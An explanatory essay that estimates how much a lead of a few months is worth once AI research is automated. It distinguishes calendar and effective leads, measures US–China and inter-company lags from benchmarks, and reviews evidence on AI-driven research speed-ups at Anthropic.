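# How much research progress a lead of a few months is worth once AI research is automated

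## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI companies use their own AI systems to do more and more of the research that produces the next ones. If the systems come to do all of it, AI progress may speed up a great deal. One company or country would reach full automation weeks or months before the rest. Writers on AI strategy disagree about what that lead would be worth. Some expect it to grow until nobody can close it, while others expect it to shrink as the whole field speeds up.

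Suppose two AI projects have the same chips, equally good staff and the same methods, but one, the leader, is three months ahead of the other, the follower. AI systems then take over research and development (R&D) in both projects, and AI progress becomes ten times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks at that pace. The question is how much the leader's three months would then be worth.

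### Two ways to state a lead

The calendar lead, L, is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The effective lead, G, is the number of years it would have taken to cover the same gap at the pace of progress before automation. The two are equal while everyone works at the old pace, so a project that is three months ahead is a quarter of a year of progress ahead, but they differ once the pace changes.

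An example in which automation only doubles the pace of research is enough to show this. Each project's level is its progress since an arbitrary start, measured in months of research at the old pace, and AI takes over the research at level 12. When the leader reaches that level, it starts gaining two levels a month. The follower is then at level 9 and keeps gaining one level a month until it also reaches level 12 and speeds up.

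| Months since the leader reached level 12 | Leader's level | Follower's level | Effective lead, in months of old-pace progress | Calendar lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 3 |

The effective lead doubles over the first three months because the leader is already moving at double speed and the follower isn't. The calendar lead stays at three months throughout, because the follower makes the same progress three months later. For example, the leader reaches level 14 after one month, and the follower reaches it in month 4.

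A lead can be counted in clock time or in ideas that only the leader has, and the two are easy to confuse. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdraws an argument from 2019 that confused them. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to make complete world domination possible.) The 2019 argument was roughly that a shorter lead is enough for dominance as technology speeds up, that leads of a few months to three years are common, and that a leading project could plausibly keep one for a few years. The mistake was in the last step, because if everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate,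 but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway.

In the table, each project speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. Suppose instead that both speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can rent the same AI systems from a third company. The leader is at 12, the follower is at 9, and both now gain two levels a month. The effective lead is still three months of old-pace progress, but the follower can now cover it in six weeks, so the calendar lead has halved. Kokotajlo's review compares a similar case, in which the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public work, to a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains slightly in distance but loses most of its lead in time. Real projects presumably fall somewhere between speeding up separately, as in the table, and speeding up together.

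### Why the answer matters

The size of the lead affects whether the leader could become dominant, whether it has time to be cautious, and whether it must expect the follower to catch up. These questions call for different measures of the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which, after automation, any gap in capabilities can only grow, so that even a small head start becomes insurmountable. The table shows how the gap can grow while the follower still reaches each of the leader's capabilities three months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use its advantage within those three months. The effective lead is probably the better measure for dominance, since it tracks how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. When a commenter suggested this to Kokotajlo, he answered "Maybe". A leader that wants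 to stop and test its systems needs to know the calendar lead. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), warns that a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese companies would push them to release models without prudent safety measures, and it hopes that the US can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is one of the competitors and is arguing for tighter export controls, but the worry about caution applies whichever country leads. Governments and rival companies, by contrast, are interested in how soon others will have the leader's abilities. Chan and colleagues write that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or that the spread of the technology might help to keep power in check.

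### What counts as progress

AI progress comes from more computing power ("compute") and from better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code where GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Software here covers nearly everything except the chips: training algorithms, data, and the code that lets a model use tools. Some software gains let a project get the same performance from less compute. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the compute needed to run the best image-recognition algorithms at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18. Other gains add abilities, like the changes that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, and are much harder to quantify.

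A project's software level, A, is how much capability its algorithms and data get from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a project doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need, its effective compute quadruples.

Because these gains multiply, researchers usually count them in doublings or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A "year of progress" can then mean the factor by which effective compute grew in an ordinary year before automation. If that factor were ten, an effective lead of two years would be a hundredfold advantage in effective compute, and a lead of three months would be about a 1.8-fold advantage (ten to the power of a quarter). METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also defined acceleration by how fast effective compute grows when it asked forecasters about a threefold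 acceleration of AI progress.

Chan and colleagues are frustrated that nobody knows how A should weigh gains in efficiency against new abilities. Any lead stated in years of progress has the same problem, so two people who agree about the facts could still give somewhat different figures for it.

The progress multiplier, m, is how many times faster AI progress runs than it did before automation. In the running example, m is ten. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) suggest thinking about a closely related multiplier this way: if a project gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in N weeks without it, the multiplier is N. (They replaced the forecast itself with a new model in December 2025.) Their number can't be used directly to calculate the effective lead, for two reasons.

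- It covers software only, with no significant growth in compute. Suppose that before automation software and compute each supplied half of the yearly growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude. If software then runs ten times faster while chips arrive at the usual rate, overall progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the old pace.
- It compares a project that has AI help with the same project at the same moment without it, and by then people may have used up the easy ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need about 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best human researcher to one vastly better. Ten times that crawl could be a good deal less than ten times the pace of the years before automation, which is the pace that the effective lead refers to.

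### How far automation has gone

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the research work that human AI researchers do. Definitions vary in what they include. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, defines full automation as AI systems driving the entire process, and it counts some hardware design as AI research. Forethought asks whether AI could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which excludes building chips and data centres.

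AI research is not yet fully automated, but it has moved quickly in that direction. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code had already passed 80% by May, so a high share of code is a poor guide to how much of the research AI has taken over.

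Experts disagree about whether full automation would bring anything like a tenfold speed-up, and the running example uses ten to keep the arithmetic easy. At a July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, since the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR's forecasters considered whether as much progress as was made in the six years from 2018 to 2024 might happen in just two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. They gave these answers in 2025, before much of the automation that Anthropic reports, so they might well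 give higher numbers now.

### The five inputs

An estimate of what a lead is worth needs five inputs, and most of them will be guesses.

1. The lead in months. Anthropic puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and concedes that such estimates are uncertain. One difficulty is that companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a comparison of public models can misplace both projects.

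2. The speed-up that automation brings at first. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* treats the size of this speed-up and its suddenness as separate matters. The table above had the pace double overnight. If the change took a year, the leader would pull away more gradually.

3. How the speed-up changes afterwards. If the pace keeps rising, the effective lead keeps growing, because the leader is always three months further along the same rising curve. If the pace falls as ideas get harder to find, the effective lead shrinks again, and in both cases the calendar lead can stay at three months. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion: accelerating AI progress driven by software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Software matters most here because a project can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better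 chips have to wait for factories. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* forecasts how many years of progress such an explosion would compress into a year or into four months, so its results come in the same unit as the effective lead.

4. The difference in compute between the two projects. Anthropic argues that a project with more compute can run more experiments, that more experiments turn up better algorithms, and that the advantage compounds into a durable lead. If so, two projects that are three months apart today may not be on the same curve at all.

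5. Spillover, meaning the progress that the follower gets from the leader's work through publication, imitation, staff moves, model outputs or theft. The use of model outputs is called distillation: one company trains its model on the answers of another's. Anthropic gives large-scale distillation as one reason that Chinese companies have stayed close, along with their talent and their skill at getting round export controls.

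The running example starts with the simplest case, in which one project leads another by three months. Each project gets a tenfold speed-up when it reaches full automation, and the multiplier then stays at ten. Both have the same compute, nothing passes from the leader to the follower, and neither slows down by choice. No real pair of projects is like this. Unequal compute and spillover can change the number of months between the two, while the size of the speed-up and how it changes later determine how much progress a project makes in each of those months.

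## Measuring the leader's advantage in months

The running example simply assumes a lead of three months. For real projects someone has to estimate the lead, usually from test scores and release dates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability. It can be a single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines many.
2. Pick a level that both projects have reached, and find the date when the leader first got there.
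3. Find the date when the follower got there.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.

Most writers call the result the follower's lag. It describes the past, because both projects must already have reached the level. The calendar lead, L, concerns the future, so a lag is a good estimate of L only if the follower keeps taking about as long as before to match the leader.

The measure also has to suit the models being compared. Once both projects score near the top of a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, even if the real gap is large. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides its history of open and closed models into eras and judges Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, by four benchmarks from that period.

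### A worked case

The easiest lag to measure is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. Raschka wanted one scale for 2024 to 2026, so he didn't use the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back to the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The dates for the two Claude models below are calculated from Raschka's day counts.

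| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Weights public | Lag on that day | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 4 November | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 1 December | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's two lags measure different things. The 64-day lag is how long open-weight developers took to reach a score of 337 after Anthropic had reached it. The 93-day lag is the time since Anthropic reached that score, which is still the best for an open-weight model, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better one. The 64-day lag is more useful for estimating L because it measures a completed catch-up. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knew yet how long open-weight models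 would take to reach that score.

The measured lead also depends on which date is used for the follower. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is the latest date to use when comparing what two companies can build, and it gives a lead of 52 days. If the concern is who can download a powerful model, the date to use is 4 November.

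Another way is to measure the gap in points and divide by the leader's pace. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. That is two points a month, but the pace changes. Claude Fable 5.1 has 166 points on this index. Claude Fable 5.2 has 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Anthropic therefore gained 8 points in at most about ten weeks. These are only two models from one company, but counting 8 points as four months in November probably overstated the calendar lead.

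### Between the top American companies

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *Takeoff Forecast*, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the fictional company OpenBrain automates its own research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. The group later graded its predictions against events up to the end of 2025 and found the race closer than it had expected, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" between the top American companies.

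One reader objected that the group hadn't said which company was ahead, and doubted that any was, since each had concentrated on different things and led in different areas. The objection seems fair, because a lead of 0 to 2 months could mean either that one company is always slightly ahead or that several take turns. If they take turns, none of them has a stable head start to use for automating research.

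Scores from the autumn of 2026 fit the lower figure. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index. Both came out in September, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, so neither company was more than a month behind the other at that level. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Argon came out in October, and Mantell and Stewart's report included its score, so Google's lag at that level was between 30 and 52 days.

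Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February, so the same calculation in the summer would presumably have given a larger number. The companies' ranking also depends on the index. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on Epoch's index, but Willison lists both at 53 on the Intelligence Index.

### Between the United States and China

Most estimates of the gap between the two countries compare closed models with open-weight ones, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. This can be misleading, since an open-weight model may be well behind the best closed models from its own country. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was about six months behind in December, twice as far as Kimi, even though it is American, and the leading American companies don't publish their best weights. If a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed,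 the comparison would miss it too.

With that caution, indexes of general ability give a lag of two to four months. Kimi's figures above fall in that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the matching method to the Intelligence Index and finds a lag of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It finds lags of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smallest on record, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

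The gap tends to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber skills. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on it in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

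In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete, sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. They wrote that Anthropic had announced the first model that could do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier.

The gap may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released only a month earlier, had one of the shortest lags so far.

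### How the measurement goes wrong

A single measurement of the gap depends heavily on its timing. In October, according to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind again, American companies having released better models. Averaging over several releases helps. Raschka gives the lag at launch for five well-known open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 in 2024 to Ergo. The lags range from 64 to 175 days and average 107 days, or three and a half months.

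#### Unreleased models

Release dates leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but the error cancels out if both companies wait equally long. If the leader waits longer, the true lead exceeds the measured one by the difference between the two delays. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had used Kimi K3.1 Pro for one. The measured lead of 52 days would then correspond to a true lead of about 82 days.

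In early 2026, the delay between a company having a model and releasing it was probably short. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that customers got the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them, and noted that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released 2 months and 12 days apart. The group agreed. But a few months later, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. A method that counts only publicly available models, as Raschka's does, omits such a model from the leader's record.

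Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company has a better model than it has released publicly. If the company answers a rival's release with a much better model within days, it must have had that model nearly ready when the two companies looked level. Other signs are limited releases and reports of which models the company's own staff are using.

#### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers can raise a model's scores on a well-known benchmark by training it on similar tasks, without making it much better at anything else. If followers do this more than leaders, the scores will understate the lag. Comparing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, is a way to check. *How far behind are open models?* did so with 17 benchmarks and about 110 results. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private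 ones.

The four-month difference is larger than many of the lags people quote. Some of it may have another cause, since private benchmarks could test harder or less familiar skills. That would still be a reason to distrust the shorter figure, because AI research is full of unfamiliar problems.

Results for GLM-5.2 show a similar split. It matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, which implies a lag of 3.4 months. In tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about three months before GPT-5.4, so the implied lag is roughly six months.

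#### Different gaps on different skills

How far a project trails can vary by area. When Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, compared with three or four on its general index. Barry's results show a lag of similar size in cyber skills. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber skills than overall. Its cyber abilities were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, while its overall abilities matched a model from December 2025.

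One exceptional model can also widen the gap on a single skill. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend. With intervals this wide, the difference between a five-month lag on one skill and a seven-month lag on another should carry little weight.

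The value of a lead depends most on skill at AI research, which none of these lags measures directly. If a follower is three months behind in answering science questions but eight months behind in running experiments, eight is the better estimate. An estimator who can't find a test of AI research skill should at least give more weight to private benchmarks and less to general indexes.

#### Products and research ability

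Even a perfect comparison of models would measure only the developers' products, not their ability to make further progress. A follower may release a good model soon after the leader because it has learned from the leader's outputs or stolen its methods, and the short lag is then weak evidence of how fast it could progress alone. A lag can also overstate how far behind a follower's ideas are, because a follower with equally good ideas but fewer chips would release its models later.

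tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this complaint in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They split the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which can't be determined from a lag measured while those companies are moving at full speed. Such a lag still shows when the follower has had comparable systems in the past, which is what we need for the calendar lead. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of two research teams working in isolation, as the running example does. If the product lag grows when the leader cuts off access to its models, that would be one sign that it differs from the lag between isolated teams.

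### The range to carry forward

A careful estimate of the gap between the top American companies is 0 to 2 months, with perhaps 3 as an outer limit to allow for unreleased models. *AI 2027* assumes a lead of 3 to 9 months, which now looks too long for this comparison.

A lead of a few months is about right for the United States over China. General indexes give the lowest estimates, private benchmarks give the highest, and cyber tests fall in between. If a single number is needed, five or six months is more defensible than the three that Kimi's latest result suggests, because the known errors mostly make China look closer than it is. These estimates compare released models, and the gap in independent research ability could fall outside their range.

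The running example's three-month lead is therefore long for one American company over another, but short for the United States over China. An average of the two ranges would fit neither pair, so it is better to do the later calculations separately for each pair.

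## Estimating how much automation speeds up research

How much a project can do with a lead of a few months depends on how fast it is moving. Estimates of that speed differ widely, even for one company in one month. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit of their internal models at about twelvefold. Both figures could be right, because they describe different quantities:

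- The task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes one piece of work with AI than without it.
- The labour multiplier is how many times faster a project's researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to get as much done without AI as they now do with it.
- The progress multiplier, m, is the speed-up of AI progress as a whole.

Only m belongs in the calculation of what a lead is worth. A large task speed-up can still result in a small m, because part of the gain is usually lost between one quantity and the next.

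### From tasks to labour

Take a researcher who spends 80% of a 40-hour week writing code and analysing data, and the other 20% choosing what to try and discussing it with colleagues. Suppose AI does the first 32 hours of work instantly and doesn't help with the rest. The researcher can then spend all 40 hours on what used to get eight. The same research takes a fifth of the time, so progress is at most five times faster, however good the AI is at coding. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

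1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI did the 32 hours of work ten times faster rather than instantly, research would go 3.6 times faster overall. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times faster. Once AI is fast at the tasks it can do, extending it to new tasks matters much more than making it faster.

The same reasoning applies to a company's code output. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer Anthropic's labour multiplier from its code output in the second quarter of 2026, using assumptions that some colleagues reject. One reader considered the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. If that other work took half of everyone's time before AI, faster coding could at most double useful code output. So if output rises by much more than that, either code can partly replace the other work or much of the new code has little value. For example,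 a team might use the extra code to test far more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Experiments on single tasks give firmer numbers for a narrower question. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain for models released four months apart, but it comes from one task with an easily measured goal. The study also compared one AI with another, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

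Trials that compare work done with and without AI have become harder to run. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models speed up software developers, unlike the models of early 2025, but METR no longer trusts its randomised trials to measure by how much. Developers had started to withhold the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because the trial might require them to do those tasks without it. The trials therefore probably understate the speedup.

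METR also tracks which tasks models can complete on their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On the paper's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

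A model with a 27-hour horizon saves less than 27 hours on average on a 27-hour task, because it fails half the time and its work has to be checked. Suppose a researcher spends three hours checking the result and does the task by hand if the model has failed. The expected time is 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If checking took 13.5 hours, the researcher would save no time.

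The effort needed for checking therefore matters a great deal, and it is greatest for work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of AI research. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If tasks like these make up the last 20% of the researcher's week, a longer time horizon on software won't raise the fivefold limit.

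### The limit set by experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If a company's chips are already in use all day, a tenfold increase in ideas might only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Economists often argue that when production needs two inputs, the scarcer one limits output. On this view, automating research labour would do little to speed up research unless the supply of chips also grew faster.

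How strong the limit is depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. A standard formula from economics treats the pace of software progress as

(½ Lᵖ + ½ Cᵖ)^(1/p)

where L is research labour and C is compute for experiments, each relative to its level before automation. (L and p have these meanings only here.) The lower p is, the harder it is to replace compute with labour. The table holds compute fixed and shows how much faster software progress becomes.

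| How well labour replaces compute | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (p = −1) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Somewhat (p = −0.5) | 2.3 | 4 |
| Fairly well (p = −0.2) | 2.8 | 32 |
| Well (p close to 0) | 3.2 | No limit |

The last three rows have similar values in the middle column but very different values in the right-hand column. Measuring today's pace could therefore rule out the top of the table without showing whether the eventual limit is 4 or 32, or whether there is a limit at all.

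Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches much the same conclusion. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, and Davidson takes this as refuting the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that a shortage would start to matter later, and the evidence doesn't rule that out.

The main reply to the economic argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can drop weak ideas early, find bugs before a large run starts and learn more from each result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI systems can do this, using eight new, open-ended tasks that resemble work at leading AI companies. The model being tested designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, but a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model gets the same agent, so none can score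 well just by writing better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a common AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

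Getting 2.3 times as much out of each chip-hour matters most if compute is the bottleneck, because it is like having 2.3 times as many chips. If labour were plentiful but could not replace compute at all, software progress would go 2.3 times faster. In the bottom row of the table, where chips matter less, it would go about 1.5 times faster. A labour multiplier may already include the benefit of better judgement, so applying this gain separately could count it twice.

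However, there are good reasons not to use the full 2.3 in a forecast. The interval runs from almost no advantage to more than a fourfold one. The experiments were tiny compared with those at companies that train frontier models, and good judgement on small runs may not carry over to large ones. Sherburn also gave every model its research problem, so the results don't measure how well models choose what to study.

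The trend in the results is also hard to read because it depends on the measure. Measured by compute efficiency, the best models' results have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final performance, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no such break. Models have become much quicker at reaching results that a human expert can achieve, but their final performance has improved at the old rate. The slower trend may well be more relevant for a leader that needs results nobody has achieved before.

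### From software to overall progress

If software supplied half of AI progress before automation, as in the earlier example, and only software speeds up, then m is halfway between 1 and the software speed-up. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten and the software speed-up is the square root of the labour multiplier, as in the bottom row of the table. Software progress then becomes 3.2 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast, so a company could truthfully report a tenfold gain in labour when m is only about two.

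Cotra does this calculation backwards, from the speed-up in progress to the labour multiplier. If overall progress has doubled, software progress must have sped up by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, and squares it to get a labour multiplier of 4 to 9. The multiplier today is probably higher, maybe ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new gain then takes more work. A multiplier of ten is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times faster. Cotra stresses that hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect.

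Cotra's figure of ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are weakly supported. Cotra's figure depends on the weight given to labour in the formula. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a labour exponent of 0.55, the top of Cotra's range falls from 9 to about 7.

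The figure of twelve comes from self-reports. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of the company's staff. It criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had found people poorly calibrated on such questions.

By the same formula, making overall progress ten times faster, as in the running example, would require software progress to run 19 times faster, which would take about 360 times the research labour. AI systems that work at many times human speed might supply that much, but today's evidence is very far from showing an increase that large. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the pace doesn't keep rising afterwards.

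### The pace at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on m comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR had the equivalent of two and a half employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

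The part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish relies mainly on the company's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

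Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Also, gaining twice as many index points a year means effective compute is growing twice as fast only if each point represents the same multiple of effective compute at every level of the index.

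Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra says it includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this because of the redactions. Seeing the hidden evidence wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because METR saw it and still writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

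#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against answers that a computer can check. A new training method can therefore speed up progress on well-specified tasks without any increase in research labour.

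Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. If research labour and experiment compute both triple, software progress also triples in Tadepalli's formula. The extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.8, so AI would account for about 40% of the acceleration.

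METR is confident, according to Lorica, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips. If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument is also somewhat weaker, because it assumes that only labour has sped up while compute has kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, the absence of a bottleneck is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would largely settle this, since Tadepalli's case is based on what the company had reason to do.

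#### Other estimates

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the speedup was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

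These figures are higher than some well-informed outsiders had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

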